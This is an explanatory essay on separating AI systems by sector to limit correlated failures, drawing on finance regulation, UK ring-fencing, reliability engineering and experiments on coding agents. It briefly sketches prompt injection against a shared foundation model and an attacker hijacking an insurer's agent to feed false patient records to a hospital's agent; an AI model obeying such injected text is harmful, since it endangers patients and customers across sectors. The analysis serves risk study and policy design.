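# Separating AI systems by sector to limit correlated failures

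## What it would mean to separate AI systems by sector

Separation by sector is the idea that the law should keep AI systems separate across sectors such as banking, health care, energy and government. The aim could be to prevent a single fault from disabling every sector at once, to prevent one company's system from running them all, or both.

The worry about correlated failures arises because few companies that build AI products train their own models. Most pay for access to a foundation model, a general-purpose AI model that can support many applications. The firm that trained the model is the provider, and the hospital or bank that uses it is the deployer. Providers are few, partly because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, a small number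 of models, mostly from the United States and China, already underpin applications in health care, finance and education. When many users rely on one model, or on models that behave alike, they form a monoculture. The term comes from farming, where one disease can kill a whole field of a single crop.

Separating AI systems by sector may require a law, even though any deployer worried about its supplier can pick another, because choices that are each sensible can be dangerous in combination. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), a paper on UK financial regulation, argues that a bank cannot see how many other firms depend on the same model, and could do nothing about it alone even if it could. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee has named this concentration as a possible source of risk to the whole financial system. Most writing on the subject concerns finance, where regulators have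 thought about system-wide failure for decades, so applying it to hospitals or power grids is an extrapolation.

### Three ways to fail together

Two systems that each break down one day in a hundred, for unrelated reasons, will be down together about one day in ten thousand, or once in 27 years. Correlated failure means they go down together more often than that. It can happen in three ways, and a law that prevents one may do nothing to prevent the others.

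In a common-cause failure, also called a common-mode failure, several systems fail from one shared flaw or event. Suppose a hospital's triage assistant and a bank's fraud filter run on the same foundation model. If an attacker finds text that makes the model ignore its instructions, that text works on both systems. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes the same pattern among agents, which are AI programs that take actions as well as answer questions. If every agent in a team uses one base model, all can fail on the same input, and their agreement on the wrong answer looks like confirmation.

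Contagion occurs when a failure in one system spreads to others through the links between them. For example, an attacker could take over an insurer's claims agent and use it to send false patient records to a hospital's agent, which then acts on them. The two agents might come from different companies and share nothing except the connection.

In the third route, common response, every system works as designed, and the harm comes from all of them reacting alike to the same event. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026) models AI advisers to ordinary investors that run on a few foundation models and follow the same four-step procedure, with the same market data and risk models. When many of them advise selling, the sales push prices down, and the lower prices go into the next round of risk checks. Inspecting any one adviser would not reveal a fault. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026)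 notes that agents with similar models and overlapping training data may converge on the same strategy without collaborating, and that the legal and competitive pressures that deter people from acting in concert do not apply to them.

Writers on AI risk often fail to distinguish contagion from failures that share a cause. The *International AI Safety Report* describes faults that "propagate" from a model to the applications that depend on it. This suggests contagion, but the applications can fail together without affecting one another. *The Innovation Tax* (2026), on US banks, defines "algorithmic coupling" as correlation between banks' AI-driven decisions that arises from shared designs, data or vendors. Its model starts with the correlation that two banks would show anyway because they face the same interest rates, then allows for extra correlation from AI, using a score between 0 and 1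 for how far their vendors overlap. This usefully separates the effect of AI from the background correlation. But using the same model and renting from the same cloud company both count as overlap, and a legislator would need to treat those two very differently.

*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) comes closer to a usable division. It distinguishes the risk from one model that everybody uses, which is common cause, from the risk of several models that fail together. The second category still mixes models with the same hidden weakness, models that herd, and models that fail because they are connected. A report for the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB, 2025), the EU body that oversees financial stability, similarly separates the small number of providers, which can create single points of failure, from the uniformity of models, which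 can amplify market reactions.

### Structure, sectors and layers

Structural separation legally requires activities to be kept in different firms, subsidiaries or systems. A conduct rule governs how a firm carries out an activity. For example, a conduct rule might require a bank to test an AI model before using it, while a structural rule might forbid the bank from using a model that also runs the electricity grid.

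The theoretical argument for structural separation is that other safeguards do not reduce the risk from a shared flaw. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) borrows a distinction from investment theory. Investors can spread their money over many companies to reduce the risk from any one of them doing badly, but this does not reduce a risk that all the companies share. In the same way, adding a tenth agent as a backup gives no protection against a flaw in the model that all ten use. The monograph concludes that redundancy, detection and the ability to reverse mistakes reduce only the risks specific to each agent, and that only "structural prevention" reduces the shared risk. Its numbers were chosen to illustrate the effect and are not calibrated to any real market, so they show that the argument is internally consistent but not how large the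 shared risk is in practice, which is what a legislator would most want to know.

A structural rule can divide the AI industry by sector or by layer. Separation by sector keeps apart the AI used in different parts of the economy. Separation by layer keeps apart the ownership of chips, cloud computing, models and applications. Proposals for separation by layer already exist, but such a rule could still allow one model company that owned no chips or data centres to serve every bank, hospital and ministry in the country. A sector rule could allow a single company to own everything from the chips to the application, as long as it stayed in one sector.

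### Where a line between sectors could run

Two AI systems can be separate in some respects and joined in others, so a rule for separating them by sector must specify what has to be separate. There are at least five ways to specify this.

| Where the line runs | Common cause | Contagion | Common response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider firm | Stops company-level events, such as insolvency | Only where the company itself is the link | Only if rival firms' models behave differently |
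| Model weights | Stops learned flaws, if the models really differ | No | Possibly, on the same condition |
| Hosting and update schedule | Stops outages and bad updates | Stops intruders moving between servers | No |
| Data and agent connections | Stops corruption of a shared data source | Yes, its main effect | Partly, if sectors use different data |
| Range of tasks | No, if the models share a base | Limits how far damage reaches | Little |

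The simplest rule to write would separate sectors by provider, so that the company that supplies the banks could not also supply the power grid. If that company went bankrupt, or a court ordered it to withdraw its product, only one sector would lose its AI. The rule would also directly serve the second purpose of separation, since no one company could run everything. Its weakness is that different companies may make similar models or rent space from the same cloud company. In market experiments with language-model agents, *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that two highly capable models from different companies made more correlated errors than two weak models from the same company. If that holds outside trading, this rule will miss the main source of correlated failures, and will miss more of it as models improve.

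A stricter rule would require each sector to use models with different weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine how it behaves. If the rule required only different weights, a provider could comply by adjusting one copy of a base model for hospitals and another for banks, but both copies would inherit the same knowledge and biases. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* rates the risk of monoculture highest in this case. The rule would therefore have to require separate training from the start, perhaps with different data. Even that may not be enough, since the *International AI Safety Report* warns that separately developed models may come to process information in similar ways and so share vulnerabilities.

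A more modest rule would let every sector use the same model but require separate computers and staggered updates. One data centre could then fail without taking down both the banks and the hospitals. A faulty update would reach one sector first, and the others could refuse it. The rule wouldn't fix a flaw already in the weights. It would also delay security fixes, leaving the sectors that update last exposed to a weakness that attackers may know about by then.

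Separating sectors by provider, weights or hosting would not protect the insurer and the hospital in the contagion example, because their agents could differ in all three and still pass on false records. Only restricting connections would, by barring agents in one sector from sending data or instructions to another except through a controlled gateway. This restriction might also stop sectors from drawing on the same data source, which would help if someone corrupted that source. But it would not remove flaws shared by copies of the same model.

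Finally, sectors could differ in the tasks their models can perform. A bank's model might be unable, or not permitted, to operate medical equipment or grid switches, so an attacker who captured it would gain control only over banking. Narrower models might also be easier to check. The *International AI Safety Report* observes that use across many sectors makes a model very difficult to test comprehensively before release. But a provider could make all its narrow models by restricting one general model, and they would then still share any flaw in it.

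Whichever line a legislator chose, the rule would need a perimeter, which defines the firms and activities it covers. For example, it would have to settle whether a hospital's billing system counts as health care or finance. All five lines run between sectors, so none would separate firms within the same sector. The investment advisers that sell together are all in finance, so a law could completely separate finance from every other sector without reducing that danger. It could even make the danger worse if regulators approved only one or two models for each sector and every bank then had to use them.

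### Existing law

No jurisdiction appears to require AI systems to be separated by sector, though this judgement is based on the best-known EU and UK regimes and could have missed a narrow rule in some country's health or defence law. Two EU laws expressly address systemic risk from digital technology, and both regulate conduct. As Hacker and colleagues explain, the Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce certain risks. The AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, and presumes that a model has the relevant capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Hacker and colleagues object that a size threshold may miss a smaller system embedded in critical infrastructure. Their objection also matters for separation, because the harm from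 a shared fault depends on who relies on the model, and many users can rely on a small one.

In the UK, the Critical Third Parties regime lets financial regulators oversee outside suppliers on which the financial system depends. Concern about reliance on a few cloud providers prompted the regime, and *The AI Resilience Gap* treats reliance on a few AI models as a newer form of the same problem. Forbidding firms to share a supplier would go much further than supervising that supplier.

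### The precedent of UK bank ring-fencing

Ring-fencing in UK banking is the main precedent for a structural rule that has operated for some years. It is a form of structural separation that places one activity in a protected subsidiary, which may stay within the same group. The rule originated in the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, when large banks combined ordinary deposit-taking with global trading and the government had to support some of them with public money. At Royal Bank of Scotland, most of the losses came from the global markets business.

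In September 2011 the government's Independent Commission on Banking, chaired by Sir John Vickers, recommended a fence around retail banking (ICB 2011). The fence was meant to stop losses in a bank's other activities from interrupting services that households and small businesses cannot go without even for a few days. The commission distinguished the fence's "location", which is the choice of activities to put inside it, from its "height", which is how much the two sides may have to do with each other. For AI, location corresponds to the range of tasks and height to the connections between agents. The commission considered a complete ban on common ownership but rejected it, partly because cutting the links that can spread harm between firms would also stop a healthy group from rescuing its retail bank with fresh capital.

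Parliament passed the Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act in 2013, and its ring-fencing regime took full effect on 1 January 2019. HM Treasury's *Safeguarding Stability, Enabling Growth* (2026) lists five banking groups with a ring-fenced bank, the protected retail subsidiary: Barclays, HSBC, Lloyds, NatWest and Santander. The rules now apply to groups with more than £35 billion of core deposits, which come mostly from individuals and small businesses. The Bank of England adds the condition that the groups have material investment banking activities. The threshold was £25 billion until 2025, when the government began loosening the rules, and it has continued to loosen them in 2026.

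Britton, Dawkes and colleagues (2016), in *Ring-fencing*, set out what goes on each side. Deposits from individuals and small businesses must be inside. The ring-fenced bank may also make mortgage and business loans. Subject to exceptions, it may not:

- trade in securities, commodities or derivatives
- underwrite new securities for companies
- have operations outside the European Economic Area
- take on exposures to most other financial institutions

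The height of the fence comes from limits on dealings within the group. A ring-fenced bank must meet its capital and liquidity requirements on its own. It may lend to its sister companies, but only on the terms it would give a stranger, and the ICB wanted the same ceiling on such exposures as for any outside party, which was then 25 per cent of the bank's capital. Most of its directors must be independent, and no more than a third of the board may sit on other boards in the group. As for sharing, the Bank of England's *CP10/26* (2026) describes the current rule: a ring-fenced bank may not regularly receive operational services from the part of its group outside the fence, unless a dedicated service company provides them. (The same paper proposes to delete that rule.)

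Ring-fencing is meant to stop trouble elsewhere in a banking group from spreading to the ring-fenced bank. The 2013 Act wrote the regime into the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, which sets out the purposes of the regulators' rules. The acts or omissions of other group members should not harm the ring-fenced bank's core work. The bank should also be able to make decisions independently of them and carry on if one of them becomes insolvent.

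Ring-fencing does not prevent both sides of the fence from having the same flaw from the start. Britton and colleagues note that a ring-fenced bank may buy services from approved suppliers outside its group. Where the ring-fencing rules cover those contracts, they are meant to keep the service running if another member of the group fails. All five ring-fenced banks, and the investment banks beside them, could therefore run their fraud checks on one foundation model without breaking these rules, though general rules on outsourcing and resilience would still apply.

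Critics made a related point about banking at the time. A client alert on the ICB's report from the law firm Reed Smith (2011) noted that Northern Rock and Bradford & Bingley, two lenders that failed in the crisis, would have been inside the fence. Both got into trouble in the kind of business the fence protects. The UK's experience since 2019 is therefore direct evidence on whether structural separation can contain contagion and what it costs to maintain. It is much less clear whether we can learn anything from it about common causes.

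## What the theory of system failure predicts

We may learn little about common causes of failure from bank ring-fencing, but reliability engineers have studied them for half a century. A nuclear plant keeps several pumps ready to cool its reactor in an emergency. If the pumps broke down for unrelated reasons, the plant would almost never lose them all at once. In practice, pumps of the same make, maintained by the same crew, sometimes fail together. Engineers began using the beta-factor model to describe this in the 1970s, and the same arithmetic works for AI models in different sectors.

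### The beta-factor model

Let p be the probability that a system fails in a given year. The beta-factor model splits it in two:

p = βp + (1 − β)p

The common part, βp, is the probability of an event that brings down the system and all its counterparts together. The independent part, (1 − β)p, is the probability of a failure that affects only one system. The common-cause share, β, is therefore the fraction of a system's failures that would also hit its counterparts at the same time. It ranges from 0, when the systems share no cause of failure, to 1, when they always fail together.

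Suppose five sectors all run on one AI model, which has a 1 per cent chance of a disabling failure each year. (All figures here are invented.) When it fails, all five sectors lose it, so the probability of a joint failure is 1 per cent. If each sector instead has its own equally reliable model and β is 0.6, a common event disables all five with probability 0.6 × 1 per cent, or 0.6 per cent. The chance that five unrelated faults disable them all in the same year is about one in a trillion. If the separate models each have a 1.5 per cent chance of failure, perhaps because each has less funding, the probability of a joint failure rises to 0.9 per cent.

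| Arrangement | Each sector fails | All five fail together | At least one fails | Expected sector failures a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared model | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0.05 |
| Five models, equally reliable | 1% | 0.6% | 2.6% | 0.05 |
| Five models, less reliable | 1.5% | 0.9% | 3.8% | 0.075 |

With equally reliable models, separation spreads sector failures over more years without reducing their expected number. At least one sector loses its AI in more years, but all of them lose it together in fewer. With the less reliable models, separation raises the expected number of failures by half and lowers the probability of a joint failure by only a tenth.

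If the shared model fails with probability p and each separate model with probability p′, separation changes the probability of joint failure from p to βp′, so it helps only if β is less than p/p′. In the example, p/p′ is 1/1.5, or about 0.67, so a β of 0.6 is just low enough. If the separate models failed twice as often as the shared one, β would have to be below 0.5, and with a β of 0.6, separation would raise the probability of joint failure to 1.2 per cent.

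Adding models also cannot reduce the probability of total failure below the common part. Suppose one model served three of the sectors and another served the other two, each with a 1 per cent chance of failure. The probability of losing all five sectors would already fall to 0.602 per cent, and three more models would lower it by only another 0.002 of a percentage point. A legislator who cared only about total failure could therefore stop at two models, but the other three would still be worth something, because with only two, a single independent fault can disable three sectors.

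No one appears to have measured β for AI systems in different sectors. The closest proxy is how often different models make the same errors on test questions. The value of β is also unlikely to stay constant. In the trading experiments in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, the more capable models shared more of their errors, so β could rise as p falls.

### Where shared errors come from

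The beta-factor model takes β as given. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) instead ask when several models, each accurate on its own, can avoid all being wrong about the same case. They study classifiers, which give a yes-or-no answer, such as whether to approve a loan. The ideal is for each classifier to learn from its own independent data. If each then has a 10 per cent chance of misjudging a particular applicant, the chance that five of them all misjudge that applicant is one in 100,000.

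Shared data can remove this protection. Suppose one in every 1,000 applicants is of a kind that a model will wrongly reject unless its training data includes an example. A training set of 1,000 cases has a 37 per cent chance of containing no such applicant, and every model trained on that set will then wrongly reject them, however many models there are. Reducing that chance to 1 per cent takes about 4,600 cases. Cohen and colleagues prove more generally that, in the worst case, reducing the probability that all the models fail on some input to γ requires more data by a factor that grows with log(1/γ). This holds for any learning method that keeps each model accurate.

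The benefit of separation depends on whether it brings in new data or only divides existing data. Continuing the example, if five companies each trained a model on 1,000 different cases, there would be a 0.7 per cent chance that all five models would miss the rare applicant. A single model trained on all 5,000 cases would have the same chance of missing them, but each of the five smaller models would have a 37 per cent chance. A rule that divided existing data between sectors would therefore give every sector a worse model without reducing the risk of this kind of joint failure.

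Dividing data can still help with other errors. If the models could learn a rule that fits the truth perfectly, two models trained on separate halves of a dataset have a better guarantee against joint error than one model trained on the whole dataset and used twice. The improvement is modest, a logarithmic factor.

When errors come from chance in the training process rather than from the data, a developer can get useful variety by training again on the same data with new random choices. Cohen and colleagues show this for "replicable" learning methods. If the random choices are held fixed, such a method trained on two different samples of data gives the same answer about a case with probability at least 1 − ρ. Suppose a single training run gets the case wrong with probability q, below one half. Then k runs all get it wrong with probability at most (2q + √ρ)ᵏ, for at least a fraction 1 − √ρ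 of the samples the developer might have drawn. With q at 5 per cent, ρ at 1 per cent and five runs, the bound is 0.03 per cent, for at least nine samples in ten. But replicability requires a great deal of data, and Cohen and colleagues conclude that using separate datasets is usually more efficient.

An appendix to the paper considers systems built on the same foundation model. Suppose, again with invented figures, that one base model in ten has a weakness that makes every system built on it wrong half the time on some kind of input, while systems on the other bases are wrong 1 per cent of the time. The average error rate is then 5.9 per cent. Five systems on five independently trained bases would all be wrong less than once in a million tries. Five systems on one base would all be wrong about 0.3 per cent of the time, over 4,000 times as often, although the average error rate is the same.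 Adapting the base separately for each sector cannot in general fix this, which supports the doubts about a rule that requires only different weights.

The theorems concern yes-or-no classifiers and inputs with one correct answer. The paper leaves models that generate text to future work. I also expect real foundation models to fall between the two cases in the example, because companies that train their own base models still use much of the same internet data.

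### Failures that spread

Contagion has different arithmetic. Take two sectors, each with a 1 per cent chance a year of a failure that starts inside it, for unrelated reasons. If only one fails, the failure spreads to the other with probability s. The probability that both end up failing is

0.01² + 2 × 0.01 × 0.99 × s

The first term is the chance that both fail on their own, which is 0.01 per cent. The second is the chance that exactly one fails on its own and causes the other to fail. If s is 30 per cent, the total is about 0.60 per cent. If separating the sectors cuts s to 3 per cent, the total falls to about 0.07 per cent.

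The wall therefore removes almost nine tenths of the joint failures, while separate models with a β of 0.6 removed four tenths. It also reduces the total from about 0.026 sector failures a year to 0.021, because some sectors failed only when a failure spread to them. This comparison depends on the numbers chosen, and a set of models with a β of 0.06 would do as well as the wall. Walls will probably do better because a regulator can find a connection and order a firm to restrict it, while β depends on training data and methods that no regulator sets directly.

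The idea of limiting spread by dividing a network has a longer history in ecology. In the 1970s, the ecologist Robert May studied model ecosystems in which species interact at random. He found that they become unstable when mα² exceeds 1, where m is the average number of links per species and α is their average strength. With four links per species, an ecosystem is stable at a strength of 0.4 and unstable at 0.6. Because strength is squared, halving it lowers mα² as much as removing three quarters of the links. If something similar held for AI systems, it would be a reason to limit how strongly agents can affect each other rather than ban most of their connections. But the equation describes randomly connected ecosystems, so it shouldn't be used to set numerical limits in law.

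May later applied this thinking to banks with Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England. In *Systemic risk in banking ecosystems* (2011), they argue for modularity, dividing a network into parts so that a failure in one cannot spread to the rest. They note that people deliberately build or manage personal computers, forests and power grids this way. They treat diversity as a separate goal, to stop banks from having the same weaknesses. Modularity mainly addresses contagion and diversity mainly addresses common causes of failure, and a network can have either without the other.

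In one account of lending between banks, cutting links can also do harm. When a bank fails, its lenders share the loss. Suppose the loss is 12 and each lender can absorb 4. With two lenders, each loses 6 and fails. With four, each loses 3 and survives. But if the loss is 20, four lenders lose 5 each and all fail, whereas only two banks would fail if there were two lenders. More connections make a failure less likely to spread, but more banks fail when it does.

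Sharing probably reduces the harm from AI failures less than it reduces the harm from loan losses. Each lender's loss on a bad loan shrinks as more lenders share it, but an agent that sends a false patient record to ten hospitals gives each of them the whole false record. In that respect, it resembles the kind of shock Haldane and May consider more dangerous, in which failing banks sell assets cheaply, prices fall, and each failure makes the next one worse. Connections between AI systems can also carry warnings and offers of help, and a wall between sectors would block those too unless its designers made an exception.

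Separated sectors also need some controlled connections. Haldane and May discuss clearing houses, which replace many direct links between banks with a single hub. This is safer only if the hub is extremely robust, and the same would apply to a controlled gateway between sectors' AI systems. The hub may also be the shared model itself. *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, a 2025 report for the ESRB by Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, describes a hub-and-spoke network in which the spokes have no exposure to each other but all suffer when the hub gets into trouble. Walls between the spokes would not prevent this.

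### Safer for each, riskier for all

A second group of models shows how choices that are sensible for each firm can endanger the whole system. In the simplest, from Haldane and May, there are N banks and N unrelated assets, and each asset has a small probability ε of falling far enough to ruin a bank that owns nothing else. If every bank holds a different asset, each fails with probability ε, and all fail together with probability εᴺ. If every bank instead spreads its money evenly across all the assets, the banks become identical, so the probability that a given bank fails, Nᴺεᴺ÷N!, is also the probability that they all fail.

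With five banks and an ε of 1 per cent, spreading the money makes a total collapse 26 times as likely. Haldane and May conclude that sameness makes each bank safer and the system riskier, but this general statement obscures how much the two effects differ in size. The chance of a total collapse rises from one in ten billion to 26 in ten billion, while each bank's own risk of failure falls from 1 per cent to almost nothing. A regulator would prefer the diverse banks only if the collapse of all five did around 20 million times as much harm as the failure of one. The argument still holds because many real assets fall together in a crisis, and spreading money across them then protects each bank much less than the formula implies.

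In *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma*, Beale, Rand and colleagues (2011) model banks that each want the mix of assets that minimises their own risk. If many banks choose similar mixes, the probability of several failing at once can rise. They assume that the damage grows faster than the number of failures. In their model systems, the expected cost to society depends largely on how much risk the banks carry overall and how much they differ. They suggest that regulators reward "diverse diversification", in which every bank spreads its risks but each does so differently. The parallel for AI would be hospitals that each sensibly choose the best-tested model, and so all choose the same one.

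Some scientists objected to basing policy on such small models. According to Scientific American's *Can ecological models explain global financial markets*, the physicist Neil Johnson wanted rigorous statistical validation first, and likened going without it to flying in a paper plane enlarged to the size of a jumbo jet. The economist Thomas Lux was more welcoming, and thought it essential to use what other fields know about networks. Johnson's objection is stronger for AI, because there are fewer past failures to validate models against.

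The models so far assume that something goes wrong, but *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that sharing an algorithm can do harm even when everything works normally. In its model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own recruiters or with an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. Suppose the algorithm ranks the candidates A, C, B. If both firms use it, one hires A and the other hires C. The second firm might have noticed that B was better than C if it had made its own assessment.

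The proof rests on two conditions:

- When two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate in either ranking is on average better than that ranking's second choice. This makes an independent second look worth having.
- A firm that hires second does better if the firm before it used a less accurate ranking, because better people are left over.

Suppose an algorithm is just accurate enough that a firm whose rival uses it does equally well with the algorithm or its own recruiters. By the condition about leftovers, a firm that relies on recruiters does better if its rival does too, so both firms would be better off if neither used the algorithm. But when its rival relies on recruiters, a firm does better with the algorithm. If the algorithm is very slightly more accurate, each firm does best to adopt it whatever the other does, even though both end up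 worse off than if neither had. This is a form of Braess's paradox, named after the finding that a new road can slow everybody's journey.

The effect is sometimes very small. In one example with three candidates, the firms' total result is about 4 per cent worse than with recruiters. In another, with three firms and four candidates, each firm gets 0.551 instead of 0.552. Under one standard model of ranking errors, sharing a ranking makes no difference, and under another, with 15 candidates, a firm can do better by using the same ranking as its competitor.

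Raghavan has since become more sceptical of the general worry. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) point out that arguments for variety usually assume separate decision-makers make independent errors, which is implausible for people and algorithms alike. They also argue that competition limits the damage, since a firm that finds information its rivals lack can hire the people those rivals overlook. They cite a result that when firms can choose between shared and independent rankings, the best possible outcome is at most twice as good as the one that self-interest produces. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) likewise finds no grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring markets it models, and *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) finds that results can improve drastically when firms respond strategically to the shared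 ranking instead of simply following it. But a factor of two is still a large loss, and as Kleinberg and Raghavan noted, a ratio of this kind means little if bad hires can cost more than they produce, because the total can then turn negative.

One system can contain variety, which is Hedden and Raghavan's most serious challenge to separation. In their simulations of 1,000 candidates, firms that shared the average of many independent assessments hired slightly better people than firms that each used one assessment, and both did better than firms that all shared a single assessment. A government could therefore ask for one system that combines several models and get many of the benefits of separation without dividing systems by sector. But the combined system would still be one product with one set of servers and one update schedule, and its remaining mistakes would reach every user at once.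 The simulations don't account for that danger because they measure how good the hires are.

Separate systems did have an advantage in learning. Hedden and Raghavan simulated people who repeatedly choose between two options of unknown quality and always take the one that looks better so far. If everyone shares the same record, an early run of bad luck can lead them all to abandon the better option permanently. If they are split into groups with separate records, it is more likely that at least one group will keep trying it. Hedden and Raghavan add that real platforms experiment deliberately, which weakens the effect.

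Almost all of this concerns organisations that compete with each other. Banks compete for borrowers and employers compete for staff, but a bank and a power grid do not compete in this way. The effect that Kleinberg and Raghavan found would arise within a sector, so a rule that gave each sector its own single model would not change it. Only the point about incentives also applies between sectors.

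### What it costs to fail together

Whether separation is worth having depends on how much worse a joint failure is than the same failures spread over time. Return to the five sectors, and let C be the cost of losing all five at once, counted in single-sector failures. If joint failure were no worse than five separate failures, C would be 5. Ignoring the rare years in which several sectors fail by coincidence, separation reduces the expected cost if

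pC > βp′C + 5(1 − β)p′

The left side is the expected harm with one shared model. The first term on the right is the expected harm from common failures among the separate models, and the second is the expected harm from their independent failures. With equally reliable models, the condition reduces to C > 5, so separation is better whenever failing together does any extra harm. With the less reliable models, C has to exceed 30, so a joint failure must be more than six times as bad as five separate ones. This condition is much harder to meet than the earlier break-even. Separation can therefore leave society worse off even when it makes joint failures rarer.

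C can be high for several reasons. When one bank fails, its customers can use another, and when one hospital fails, ambulances can go elsewhere, but a failure that affects everybody removes these alternatives. The same few engineers may also have to repair every system. Sectors also rely on each other in ways unrelated to AI. Cecchetti and colleagues warn that a failed AI system in the power grid or the telephone network could halt digital payments and quickly become a financial crisis. A hospital that can manage for a day without its AI, or for a day without electricity, may not manage without both.

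The case for separation is weaker for less conspicuous errors. If a shared model misreads some scans and also misjudges some loans, the loan errors don't make the patients worse off. A shared fault may even be easier to fix, since one correction serves everyone and more users can notice the problem. Failing together therefore probably adds the most harm in outages and deliberate attacks, and little or none when mistakes are scattered and do not interact.

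### What the models leave out

In the beta-factor model, a common event takes down every system, and any other fault takes down just one. Real faults could easily hit three sectors out of five, for example those that use the same programming library. The model also leaves out detection and repair. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) follows the engineering convention that distinguishes a fault, such as a design mistake, from a failure, which is a departure from what the system should do. A system can contain a fault for years without failing, and a separate safeguard may catch the resulting error before the system fails. Five sectors could therefore share a fault without failing together if they met the triggering conditions on different days and the first to fail warned the rest.

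Attackers do not fit the arithmetic well either, because they adapt to a law. A model that runs five sectors is a more valuable target than a model that runs one, so its p may rise with the number of its users. Separate models are each less valuable targets, but they give an attacker five systems to probe for the weakest. Which effect is larger would depend on how well each sector could defend its own model, and none of these papers estimates it.

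The beta-factor model omits common response. Bloomfield and Rushby stress that failures in complex systems often come from unexpected interactions between parts that each work as specified. They cite the collapse of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management and the banking crisis of 2008 as examples. By the model's definition, AI advisers that all recommend selling have not failed, so prices would still crash even if p were zero.

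## Experiments on whether separately built AI systems fail together

The case for separate models depends heavily on the common-cause share, β, which remains unmeasured across sectors. But researchers have given the same task to many separately built systems, first programs written by people and now AI models, and recorded which ones failed together.

### Students and coding agents write the same program

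N-version programming is an old method for making critical software more reliable. Several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run on every input, and the system uses the majority answer. If three versions each fail on one input in 1,000, and their failures are independent, at least two will fail together on about three inputs in a million.

In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently (*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*). Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a version of the same program without consulting each other. It had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment, and then all 27 ran on the same million random inputs.

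Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst got more than 99 per cent of the inputs right. Yet two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If they had failed independently at the same individual rates, this would have happened on about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post on a software engineering blog. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

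About half of the faults involved more than one program, and the shared faults appeared at both universities. Four students, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Knight and Leveson thought some parts of a problem might be harder than others, so that different people make mistakes in the same places. They did not blame the specification, since an earlier experiment had exposed its ambiguities. Some advocates of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused them of misdescribing it.

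In June 2026, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents that write and test software (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*). They used the original specification, five agent systems and 23 models, and asked for a version in each of three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a version that passed the entry tests, and 27 of those versions never failed on a million random inputs. On 429 of the inputs, two or more versions failed, compared with about 115 expected if the versions failed independently.

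Voting still reduced failures a great deal. A single version failed 387.44 times on average. Ron and colleagues tested majority voting in every possible group of three versions, 17,296 groups in all, and the average group failed 130.99 times.

Both results hold because voting removes a fault that only one version has but does little about a fault that many versions share. One version failed 10,469 times, more than all the others combined, and the other members of its groups almost always outvoted it. A different fault made many versions fail on the same 419 inputs. If 18 of the 48 versions had this fault, the totals would match the published ones almost exactly, and the failures would break down as follows.

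| Source of failures | Average single version | Average group of three |
|---|---|---|
| The one very unreliable version | 218 | Almost none |
| The fault shared by 18 versions | 157 | 131 |
| Everything else | 12 | Almost none |
| Total | 387 | 131 |

If a fraction q of a large pool of versions has a fault, the chance that at least two of three randomly chosen versions have it is 3q² − 2q³. Here q is 37.5 per cent, so that chance is about 32 per cent, and voting removes only about a sixth of the harm. When q is above 50 per cent, voting does more harm than good, because the faulty versions usually outvote the sound ones.

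The shared fault was a mistake in geometry. The program has to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points. If the points lie almost in a line, that circle is far larger than the smallest one that would contain them. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in several agent systems. Among pairs of versions that each failed at least once, 65 per cent of pairs from the same agent system and 55 per cent of pairs from different systems failed on exactly the same inputs.

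Sectors with their own models would not vote, so the benefit of separation depends on how often all their models would fail at once. Suppose each of five sectors chose a different one of the 48 versions at random. There would be a 92 per cent chance that at least one sector had the geometry fault, but only a 0.5 per cent chance that all five did. If the five sectors shared one randomly chosen version, both chances would be 37.5 per cent. So although these versions failed together much too often to be independent, giving each sector a different one would have prevented nearly all the cases in which this fault made all five sectors fail. The calculation overstates the benefit of separation, because real sectors would not choose at random and might all favour the same few leading products.

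### How much of the expected benefit survives

The launch program is only one task, whereas Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) used 224 programming contest problems, twelve models and five programming languages in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They first discarded programs that failed three basic tests. Then they compared how much more reliable a voting group was than its average member with the improvement expected if failures were independent.

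Groups of three programs achieved 43 per cent of the expected gain, and groups of five achieved 44 per cent. When all the programs in a group came from the same model, the figures fell to 27 and 24 per cent. Using different models therefore helped, but the gain was still less than half of what was expected. Average reliability rose from 0.88 for a single program to 0.91 for a group of five.

Other kinds of variety mattered less. Groups of three achieved 44 per cent of the gain when they mixed programming languages, up from 37 per cent. Mixing prompts, for example by asking the model to reason step by step or to be creative, raised the share only from 41 to 44 per cent. A rule that let every sector use the same model with different instructions would probably achieve little.

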